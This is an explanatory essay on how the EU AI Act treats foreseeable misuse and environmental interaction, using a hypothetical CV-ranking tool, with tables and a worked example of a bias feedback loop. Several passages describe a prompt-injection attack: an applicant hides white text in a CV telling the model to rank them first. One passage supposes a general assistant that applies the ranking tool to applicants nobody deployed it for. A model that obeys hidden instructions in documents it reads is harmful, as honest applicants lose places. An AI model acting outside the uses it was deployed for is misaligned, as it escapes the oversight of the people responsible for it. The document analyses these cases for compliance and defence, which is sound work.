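# Testing for reasonably foreseeable misuse and interaction with the environment under the EU AI Act

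## What does the AI Act regulate, and when do its rules apply?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages that run to 2028. It applies to companies in the EU, and to companies elsewhere that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output that people use there. Its rules depend on the risk that an AI system poses. The Act bans a few practices, such as inferring students' emotions in schools (except for medical or safety reasons). Makers of chatbots and image generators must let people know that they are dealing with a machine or its output. The Act places almost no duties on most ordinary software. The heaviest duties concern what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, and the duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse applies mainly to these systems.

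### A product-safety law for software

Lawmakers modelled the AI Act's high-risk rules on EU product-safety law, which governs products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A toy maker doesn't need a government licence, but before selling a toy it must make sure the toy meets legal requirements, keep the evidence on file, and attach the CE marking. The AI Act applies much the same procedure to high-risk AI systems. Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Unlike toy-safety law, the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so treating a person unfairly counts as harm even when there is no risk of injury.

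Article 3 defines the Act's main terms, and AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces it in an unofficial copy of the original text. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The testing duties fall mostly on the provider. A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation or sales material, including the context and conditions of that use.

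The provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some products need an assessment involving an independent organisation, called a notified body, but most high-risk software does not. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and border control. Of the systems it covers, only biometric ones currently require a notified body, according to recital 43 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer. Providers of other Annex III systems do the assessment themselves. The company that wants to sell the system therefore also chooses the tests, runs them and judges the results, and an authority may see the file only later, if at all.

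Harmonised standards limit this freedom somewhat. These are European technical standards written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act's requirements are broad (a system must reach an "appropriate" level of robustness, for instance), and the standards are meant to turn them into criteria an engineer can check. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by other means that its system meets those requirements.

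The duties continue after the sale. Through post-market monitoring, the provider collects and reviews experience from actual use to notice when it must correct something. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules in most cases. According to Eduverse's guide to the amended text, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines for breaking most of the duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

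### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a software company licenses a large language model from an AI developer. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to a database of applications, adds an interface for recruiters and sells the result to employers. An employer with 400 applications for one post loads them into the tool along with the job description. The tool scores each applicant and shortlists ten, and a recruiter decides whom to invite. According to the instructions for use, the tool ranks applicants for office jobs from CVs in English, French or German, and a trained recruiter reviews the ranking before rejecting anyone.

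Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicants are neither, although they bear most of the risk.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers systems that are part of a regulated product, such as a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment, and Article 6(2) covers systems whose use is listed in Annex III. The ranking tool falls under Article 6(2) because point 4(a) of the annex covers recruitment systems, in particular those intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

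The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, describes almost exactly this product, a matching tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". The Commission classes the tool as high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision and could push women or people with disabilities down the list. On the Commission's reading, human involvement does not by itself take a tool out of the high-risk category, as *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, warns clients. It helps only as evidence that the system does something narrow or preparatory, or merely improves work that a person has already finished.

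Article 6(3) exempts systems that carry out narrow procedural tasks from the high-risk category. The European Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews and software that sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database. A provider relying on this exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system. A tool that helps applicants polish their own CVs falls outside point 4(a) altogether.

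These examples come from the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were open for comment until 23 July 2026. The details could change, but probably not the basic rule that classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies. The Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* makes this purpose one of two threshold questions, along with whether the software is an AI system at all. Two products with the same code can therefore fall into different categories because their makers describe them differently. For example, a firm that sells a CV database and a firm that sells a CV ranker may have licensed the same model.

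### Systems and models

Shared models like that one have their own chapter in the Act. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The language model inside the ranking tool is a general-purpose AI model. It becomes an AI system only when somebody adds other components, such as the instructions, the data connections and the recruiter's screen.

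The distinction determines who tests what. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The software company has to evaluate its ranking tool as a hiring tool, under Articles 8 to 15. Separate articles cover the model's developer, who has serious testing duties only for the most capable models and does not have to test how the model ranks accountants. Neither set of tests can replace the other, because a model that refuses to help build weapons may still mark down applicants with gaps in their CVs.

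This leaves the software company responsible for a product whose most important part it did not make and probably cannot inspect. Article 25(4) is meant to ease this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including model developers, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The European Union rewrote this provision in the Omnibus and made breaches of it punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, except for developers of general-purpose models, who are covered even when they release a model openly. It is unclear how much access a small software company will get from a large model developer in practice.

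If the model's developer sold its own ranking tool, the supervisor would also change. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has exclusive competence over most systems built on a model developed by the system's maker or by another company in the same corporate group. A national authority supervises an independent software company.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have begun on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus delayed both dates. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the ranking tool, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

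The main reason for the delay was missing standards. In recitals 2 and 40, the European Union also cited late guidance and member states that had not set up their authorities in time, and it argued that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without justification. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others, including the one on risk management that matters most for misuse, were still in development that month. Cooley, a law firm, describes the 16 extra months for Annex III systems as time to finish the standards and for companies to build compliance programmes around them. But the new dates are fixed in the Act, so they will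 not change automatically if the standards are late again.

Under Article 111(2), the Act's rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The bans apply regardless. Recital 39 applies this exemption to the type and model, so once one unit has been sold in time, every later unit of the same design is also exempt. A ranking tool first sold in November 2027 could in principle stay on sale for years without its provider evaluating misuse under Article 9. The exemption may offer little protection to products built on language models, because their makers regularly switch to newer models. The recital does not settle whether such a switch is a significant change of design.

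Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley presents this as a longer deadline for public-sector systems generally. But the rule appears in the paragraph on older systems, so it seems more natural to apply it only to those. A new system for a public employment agency would then have to comply from December 2027, like any other new system.

The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which set out the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The rules on testing in real-world conditions and on post-market monitoring are in other chapters and formally took effect on 2 August 2026, although it is unclear what a provider would have to monitor before the classification rules apply.

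### What the Omnibus changed for testing

The Omnibus does not amend the core provisions on risk management (Article 9), information for deployers (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Osborne Clarke's redline, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the definitions of intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse are also unchanged since 2024. Commentary written before July 2026 on the wording of those articles therefore still holds, even where its dates are wrong.

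Under the amended Article 72, on post-market monitoring, the Commission can no longer impose a common template for monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance, including a template that providers need not use, by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

Other amendments change where the core articles apply. A system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, now counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in that law. For AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people at least as well, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. These articles no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. Providers of AI in regulated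 products may now also test in real-world conditions, which the Act previously allowed only for Annex III systems.

Foreseeable misuse is already part of one rule in force. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can also cover a system built for other purposes if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse". It applies to all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk.

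The table lists the provisions relevant to misuse, interaction with the environment, and testing. For the high-risk duties, it gives the dates for Annex III systems.

| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(12) and (13) | Definitions of intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1a) | Misuse and safeguards under the ban on sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 |
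| Article 9 | Risk management and testing | 2 December 2027 |
| Recital 65 | Risk management and the system's environment | No date of its own |
| Article 13 | Information for deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 55 | Evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
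| Articles 60 and 60a | Testing in real-world conditions | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 72 | Post-market monitoring | 2 August 2026 |

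## What counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse?

Under the AI Act, a person can misuse a system without meaning any harm. An employer that feeds Polish CVs into a ranking tool whose instructions cover only English, French and German is misusing it, even if nobody there noticed the restriction. The provider must take such misuse into account if it is reasonably foreseeable. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse does not specify how thoroughly the provider must look for possible misuses or whether deliberate abuse counts.

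### The definition in Article 3(13)

Under Article 3(13), people misuse an AI system when they depart from its intended purpose. The misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from "interaction with other systems", which may themselves be AI systems.

The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies, so people can misuse a system while doing the job they bought it for. An employer that leaves the required review of the ranking to an untrained temp is using the tool outside its intended purpose, even though the employer is still hiring office staff. A bad result is not in itself misuse. If the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their CVs while everyone follows the instructions, that is a risk of the intended use, and the provider can't blame the employer for it.

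The words "interaction with other systems" cover cases in which software takes a system outside its purpose. Suppose the employer connects the tool to its email program, which automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. No recruiter ever decides to skip the review, but the review doesn't happen. (Recital 65 also mentions risks from a system's environment, which the next section covers.)

AI agents make such cases harder to classify because they plan and act with little supervision. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) considers a general assistant with access to a company's internal systems that begins to contribute to high-risk tasks, although nobody deployed it for them. If such an assistant ran the ranking tool on applicants for warehouse jobs, that would be an interaction with another AI system, and so could count as misuse of the tool even though no human chose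 it.

### "Readily predictable" behaviour

Recital 65 words the duty slightly differently. According to the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, a provider should cover uses that can reasonably be expected to result from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the characteristics and use of the particular system. On its own, this seems narrower than Article 3(13). For example, a software company might discover only after a month of talking to customers that recruiters paste interview notes into the field meant for CVs. The company could have foreseen this with reasonable effort, but hardly anyone would call it readily predictable.

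The narrower reading is probably wrong. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but under settled EU case law it can't override the article's wording. The recital also seems to repeat an older formula from product safety, where "readily predictable" has long been part of the definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, defines the term as a use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, and the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive define it almost identically. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), an analysis of the Commission's 2021 proposal, also traces the Act's risk-management process to Guide 51.

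In product safety, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers fairly ordinary human failings. ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety, gives examples such as losing concentration, reacting by reflex when something goes wrong, taking the easiest route through a task, and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running. A typical case is a worker removing a guard because it slows the job down. The manufacturer has to consider this even if the manual forbids it.

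Guide 51 also includes the behaviour of all types of users, including children and elderly people. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, has a similar note covering "all types of relevant users". The draft otherwise keeps the wording of Article 3(13) almost unchanged and does not adopt the recital's phrase.

Experience with machinery may be a poor guide to how often people will misuse software that makes decisions about others. A worker who removes a machine's guard risks their own fingers, which is some reason not to do it, but a recruiter who skips the review faces no comparable risk, because the harm falls on applicants who will usually never learn of it.

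Under Recital 65, addressing misuse should not require additional training of the system, although the recital encourages such training where appropriate. This limits only the required remedies, so a misuse that the provider could reduce only by retraining still belongs in the risk assessment.

### Where the intended purpose ends

Misuse is by definition a use outside the intended purpose, according to paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026). Since the provider writes the documents that define this purpose, it can to some extent place uses outside it by defining it narrowly. The Commission tried to limit this control in paragraph 12. A provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses too,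 in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ruling them out in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

A foreseeable use can therefore be either part of the intended purpose or a misuse, depending on the provider's materials. If the provider of a general office assistant runs an advertisement in which a manager uses it to compare job candidates, recruitment is probably part of the intended purpose, which would make the assistant high-risk. If the provider clearly rules out recruitment in every document and advertises only meeting notes, a manager who still uses the assistant to compare candidates is misusing it.

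One could object that the Commission is replacing the purpose specified by the provider with any foreseeable use. The objection is weak where the provider has advertised a use, because Article 3(12) counts sales material and statements as evidence of the purpose, but it is stronger where the provider has said nothing about the use. The guidelines are still a draft and aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission has promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December.

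Article 9 requires makers to evaluate misuse only for high-risk systems. If the office assistant's maker consistently excludes recruitment from its intended purpose, and so keeps it out of the high-risk category, Article 9 does not require the maker to study what happens when managers use it for recruitment anyway, however predictable that is.

The ranking tool is high-risk either way, so its provider cannot escape the duty by drafting a narrow purpose, but the purpose does affect the standard the tool has to meet. Suppose the provider advertises "the best people for any role" on its sales page but limits the tool to office jobs in the instructions. By the logic of paragraph 12, ranking warehouse applicants would probably be an intended use, and the provider would have to show that the tool ranks them accurately. If the sales page also limited the tool to office jobs, the same use would be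 misuse. The provider would then have to evaluate and reduce the risk, perhaps by blocking job descriptions for other kinds of work, but the tool would not have to rank warehouse applicants well.

Wesley Horion, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments* (2026), reads the draft as requiring providers to document all intended and "reasonably foreseeable" uses. This goes slightly further than the draft's general paragraphs, which require a clear description of the use the provider envisages. But the advice is sensible, because a provider can hardly exclude a use consistently without having written it down.

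### Whose foresight, and at what time?

Article 3(13) does not specify who must be able to foresee the misuse. The test can hardly be what the actual provider foresaw, since a company that never thought about its customers would then have the fewest duties. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, treats the duty to anticipate misuse as part of the Act's wider reliance on reasonableness. On that approach, the test is what a reasonable provider of this kind of system would expect, much as a court in a negligence case considers what a careful person would have expected.

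Schuett defines the terms more concretely, for risks in general. A risk is known if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen, and "known" includes whatever the provider could have found out with reasonable effort. An entry in a public database of AI incidents or wide press coverage of an incident is enough to make a risk known. A risk is foreseeable if it has not yet materialised but the provider can already identify it.

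Providers also need to know when they may stop looking for possible misuses. Schuett's rule of thumb is that the greater the potential harm, the more effort a provider must put into foreseeing it, so a provider could hardly ever claim that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. The rule isn't in the Act, and it is somewhat circular, because a provider has to think of a misuse before it can judge how bad the misuse would be. It works better for whole systems than for single misuses. For example, a tool that can keep thousands of people out of work warrants a longer search than one that schedules interviews.

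The product's design matters too, because the recital ties predictability to the characteristics of the particular system. If the ranking tool has a button labelled "reject all others", its provider can readily predict that recruiters will reject people without reading their applications.

What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Under recital 65, risk management continues throughout a system's life, and the provider must regularly review and update it. Suppose a landlord buys the ranking tool and uses it to choose tenants, entering a description of the ideal tenant instead of a job description. The provider might reasonably have missed this before release. Once its support staff have answered two or three questions from landlords, it can no longer say it didn't know. As Schuett points out, the duty to evaluate risks found through post-market monitoring covers even misuse that was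 unforeseeable at first, if the provider has data showing that it happens.

Schuett reports that in 2022 the French and then the Czech presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed deleting the evaluation of misuse from this part of Article 9. The final Act kept the evaluation but adopted a limit that both presidencies had proposed. Under that limit, now in Article 9(3), the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. A provider may therefore foresee a misuse and still have no duty to act on it, if nothing within its control would reduce the risk.

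### Deliberate misuse and attacks

People can deliberately use a system in ways that depart from its purpose, and some of them mean harm. In a second note to the draft standard's definition, CEN-CENELEC state that misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". ISO 14971 contains the same note. The note covers at least the recruiter who knows that the instructions require a review and skips it to save time. It is less clear whether it also covers someone who sets out to harm others or commit a crime. A note in a draft standard could not settle that question, because a standard can't change a definition in the Act.

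Reasonably foreseeable misuse can arguably be read more narrowly, to exclude malicious acts. The machinery examples all concern people trying to get their work done. IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, has a separate category of "abnormal use", which includes sabotage and reckless use that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through user interface design. Article 15(5) of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It might seem odd to regulate attacks separately if every attack were also misuse under Article 9.

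The broader reading, which includes deliberate misuse, is stronger, at least for people who have legitimate access to the system. Article 3(13) contains no exception for bad intentions. Lawmakers used the same term in this year's ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. People who request such images generally know what they are doing, so the term would have little effect there if it covered only accidents and shortcuts. An employer that wants to discriminate is a predictable customer for a tool that ranks job applicants. Leaving that employer out of the risk assessment would be hard to reconcile with the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights.

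Interference by outsiders is harder to classify. Suppose an applicant adds white text to a CV, invisible to a recruiter, that instructs the language model to rank the applicant first. The applicant is allowed to submit a CV but not to instruct the tool, and so is probably an unauthorised third party under Article 15(5). It is debatable whether the applicant also "uses" the tool, as misuse requires.

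Whether the hidden text is only an attack or also misuse affects what evidence the provider needs. The shortcut for systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act applies to the cybersecurity part of Article 15 but not to Article 9. The provider's cybersecurity file may therefore be enough for an attack alone, but if the text is also misuse, the provider must also consider the effect on the honest applicant who drops from tenth place to eleventh. It is safer to evaluate the hidden text under both articles.

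### When the employer becomes the provider

A deployer that misuses a system normally remains a deployer. But Article 25(1), reproduced with this year's amendments on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, lists three situations in which a deployer or another company takes on the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
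- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The ranking tool is already high-risk, so a change of purpose matters under the second situation, substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

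Schnurr gives an example similar to the ranking tool. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then reconfigures the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and require a new conformity assessment. It is less certain that the modification would be substantial if the retailer only extended the unchanged system to all its job roles. Schnurr thinks that moving from one use listed in Annex III to another can be presumed substantial, whereas expanding within a single listed use is ambiguous.

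There must be a threshold at which use outside the intended purpose changes that purpose, though the Act doesn't state one. If every such use changed the purpose, the first employer to misuse the tool would become its provider, and the software company would rarely have to answer for misuse. A workable reading is that individual recruiters who depart from the purpose are misusing the tool, and that the purpose changes when their employer adopts the new use as its own, for example by reconfiguring the tool or writing the use into its hiring procedure. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may clarify this.

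The same difficulty arises with general assistants. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds the position much less clear when HR staff only use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, is among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. The concern is still fair, because few employers could carry out a conformity assessment.

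The word "foreseen" in Article 3(23) also causes a problem. A software company that lists promotion decisions among the foreseeable misuses of its tool has, in one sense, foreseen that change in use. If this were enough to stop the change from counting as a substantial modification, the company would remain responsible because it had been careful, while a less careful competitor could pass its duties on to the customer. It makes more sense to treat a change as foreseen only if the provider assessed it and allowed for it, not if the provider only predicted it in order to warn against it.

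When the duties do pass to the employer, the software company stops being the provider of that system but remains the provider of the copies that other customers use. Under the amended Article 25(2), it must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A company is exempt from this requirement if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exemption helps the makers of general assistants, but it seems not to help the maker of a ranking tool that was high-risk from the start.

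### Five uses of the ranking tool

The table applies these distinctions to the ranking tool. The last three classifications are open to dispute.

| Use | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter uses the tool's settings to lengthen the shortlist from ten names to thirty | Intended use | The provider built the setting and explains it in the instructions |
| A recruiter invites the top ten and rejects the other 390 applicants unread | Foreseeable misuse | It breaks the condition that a trained recruiter reviews the ranking first, and time pressure makes it easy to predict |
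| A recruiter words the job description so that older applicants sink in the ranking | Foreseeable misuse, on the broader reading | The recruiter has legitimate access, and some employers predictably discriminate |
| An applicant hides instructions to the model in a CV | Attack under Article 15(5), and arguably misuse | The applicant exploits a weakness to change the output, but may not count as a user |
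| An employer adds performance reviews and ranks its own staff for promotion | Change of purpose, which probably makes the employer the provider | Annex III lists promotion separately from recruitment, and the employer has altered both the data and the task |

Small changes in the facts would move some of these uses to another row. If the provider advertised the tool as a way to hire without reading CVs, rejecting 390 people unread would arguably be an intended use, whatever the instructions required. If one manager ran a few colleagues' CVs through the unmodified tool out of curiosity before a promotion round, that would more naturally count as misuse than as a change of purpose. Even for the first row, the provider should assess the whole range of settings it offers because, as Schnurr notes, an employer that adjusts the scoring weights or the cut-off can shift a system's risks without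 touching its code or training data.

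## What does interaction with the environment cover?

An AI system can cause harm even when everyone follows its instructions for use and its code has not changed. For example, an employer might update the database that feeds the tool it uses to rank job applicants. The old version wrote "present" as the end date of an applicant's current job, and the new one leaves the field blank. The tool counts a blank as zero months of experience, so applicants who currently have a job rank lower.

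Under Recital 65, the risks that providers should manage include those that arise when a system interacts with "the environment within which it operates". The Act does not define "environment", but Article 3(1) describes AI systems as producing outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so the word must include software as well as places. The natural reading covers the people, organisations, hardware, software, data and other AI systems that a system interacts with in use, and any physical conditions that affect the interaction.

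### The provisions that bind providers

The duty to consider the environment comes mainly from Article 9, since a recital creates no duty by itself. Article 9 does not use the word "environment", but it requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose, and that purpose includes the context and conditions of use. Employers will connect a ranking tool to databases that change, so the blank dates would belong in the risk assessment even without the recital.

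In AGORA's copy, Article 9(5) also requires the provider, when choosing remedies, to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer and the "presumable context" of the intended use. The word "presumable" suggests that the provider may work from reasonable assumptions without visiting every customer, but those assumptions must fit its market. If most buyers are small firms without an HR department, a technical warning in the manual won't reduce the risk much, and the provider should consider making the tool itself detect the blank dates.

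Article 10(4) applies the same idea to data. The data sets used to train and test a system must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where it is intended to be used, as far as its purpose requires. A system trained on English CVs from London banks may perform poorly on English CVs from Warsaw, where applicants describe their qualifications differently.

Of the provisions discussed here, only Article 15(4) mentions the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. For example, the ranking tool might reject a batch with far more blank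 dates than usual.

Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read "as resilient as possible" as the more specific rule, which the provider must still balance against the Act's other requirements. They note that it is stricter than the rule on cyberattacks, which requires systems only to be "resilient", and explain the difference on the ground that unintentional failures lie mainly within the provider's control. A provider has much less control over errors in an employer's database than over bugs in its own code, so a court might reasonably expect less of the provider for database errors.

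The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to describe how the system interacts, "or can be used to interact", with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. This includes connections that the provider does not recommend. If the ranking tool has an interface through which an employer could link it to automatic rejection emails, the documentation must cover that interface. Although documenting a connection is separate from testing it, a provider that has listed one will struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen the risk.

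After a system is sold, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider's monitoring to include an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds "other devices and software", most of which are not AI systems. A recital can't widen an article, so this duty probably covers only other AI systems. The difference may matter little, because the provider must also collect enough performance data to check that the system still meets all the high-risk requirements. Much of that data will have to come from employers.

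None of these provisions gives the provider a list of environmental risks to check. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. Only 27 directly addressed an AI-specific source of risk, and none of the 18 in Article 9 did. Its list of 40 risk sources includes feedback loops but not distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The raters were all AI engineers or researchers at one institution, and they agreed least about which requirements concerned AI risks. Article 10(4), which the list places under poor data preparation, is also arguably close to a rule on distribution shift. But the paper is convincing in its broader finding that the Act leaves providers to work out most environmental risks for themselves.

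### Six kinds of interaction

The table sorts interactions by how they cause harm. A single failure can involve several of them.

| Kind | How harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions | Light, noise, wear or new equipment alters what the system receives | A hospital replaces its X-ray machine, and the new images look different from those the model learned from |
| Connected software and data | Another program changes the format or meaning of an input without triggering an error message | The updated database leaves the end dates of current jobs blank |
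| Users and affected people | People change their behaviour as they get used to the system | Recruiters check the ranking less closely, and applicants copy phrases from the job description |
| The organisation around the system | Staffing, targets or procedures undermine a safeguard | An employer gives one trained recruiter 2,000 applications to review in a day |
| Other AI systems | One system's output becomes another's input | Chatbots write most of the CVs, which become so alike that the tool can hardly tell applicants apart |
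| Effects of outputs on later inputs | Decisions based on the output shape the data that the system receives later | The tool learns from the people it shortlisted |

Physical conditions hardly affect the ranking tool, except when an applicant sends a blurred photograph of a paper CV. They matter far more in medicine, as in the X-ray example from Nolte and colleagues. The scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose can all affect a system that reads CT scans.

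Among users, the best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of this tendency. A recruiter who opens every application, as the instructions require, but always agrees with the ranking has arguably not misused the tool. Applicants never see the instructions, so the provider can't tell them how to behave. They do nothing wrong by copying phrases from a job description, but once everybody does it, the phrases no longer help the tool identify good candidates.

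Whether an organisational problem counts as misuse can depend on the instructions for use. Under Article 13(3), they must state the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy or lead to risks. If the instructions don't cover workload, the employer with 2,000 applications is part of the environment the provider should have planned for. If they limit a recruiter to 100 applications a day, that employer is using the tool outside its intended purpose, but the provider still has to evaluate the risk if such overloading is foreseeable.

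The provider may also have no right to information about other companies' products that interact with its system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, limits the written agreements with suppliers to what is "used or integrated in" a high-risk system. The agreements therefore cover the language model inside the ranking tool, but not the chatbots that applicants use, and probably not an email program that the employer connects itself.

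Checking each part separately can miss these failures. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results, and they acknowledge that components may depend on one another. In the example of the blank dates, the database exports what its maker intended, and the tool handles blanks as designed. A recruiter with enough time might notice that the top ten are all unemployed. The harm results from the new export format and the rushed review together, and a test of the tool alone would include neither.

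### A feedback loop in numbers

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, Article 15(4) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain.

The figures in this example are invented. An employer uses an AI tool to shortlist applicants for ten office jobs each quarter, and each job receives 400 applications. Of the 4,000 applicants, 2,000 have taken a career break and 2,000 have not, and the two groups are equally qualified. The tool shortlists ten people per job, or 100 in total, so a fair ranking would give each group about 50 places. But the tool treats a career break as a lack of experience, so applicants with a break are only 0.8 times as likely to be shortlisted as those without.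 The first quarter's shortlists therefore contain 44 people with a break and 56 without.

The recruiters invite everyone on the shortlists. The tool then updates itself, treating each invited applicant as an example of a good candidate. From these examples it learns that people with a break are 0.8 times as likely to be good candidates, and its original error lowers their chances again. In the second quarter, their relative chance is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In quarter *n* it is 0.8ⁿ. If *r* is the relative chance, people with a break get 100 × *r* / (1 + *r*) of the 100 places.

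| Quarter | Relative chance of an applicant with a break | Places for people with a break | Places for people without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 44 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 39 | 61 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 34 | 66 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 29 | 71 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 25 | 75 |

By the fifth quarter, people with a career break still send half the applications but get a quarter of the places. The bias grows because the original error acts again after every update. If the tool only copied the proportions of its last shortlist, the loop would keep the relative chance at 0.8 rather than lowering it. Excluding the tool's own shortlists from its training data would also keep the figure at 0.8, because this breaks the loop but does not correct the original error.

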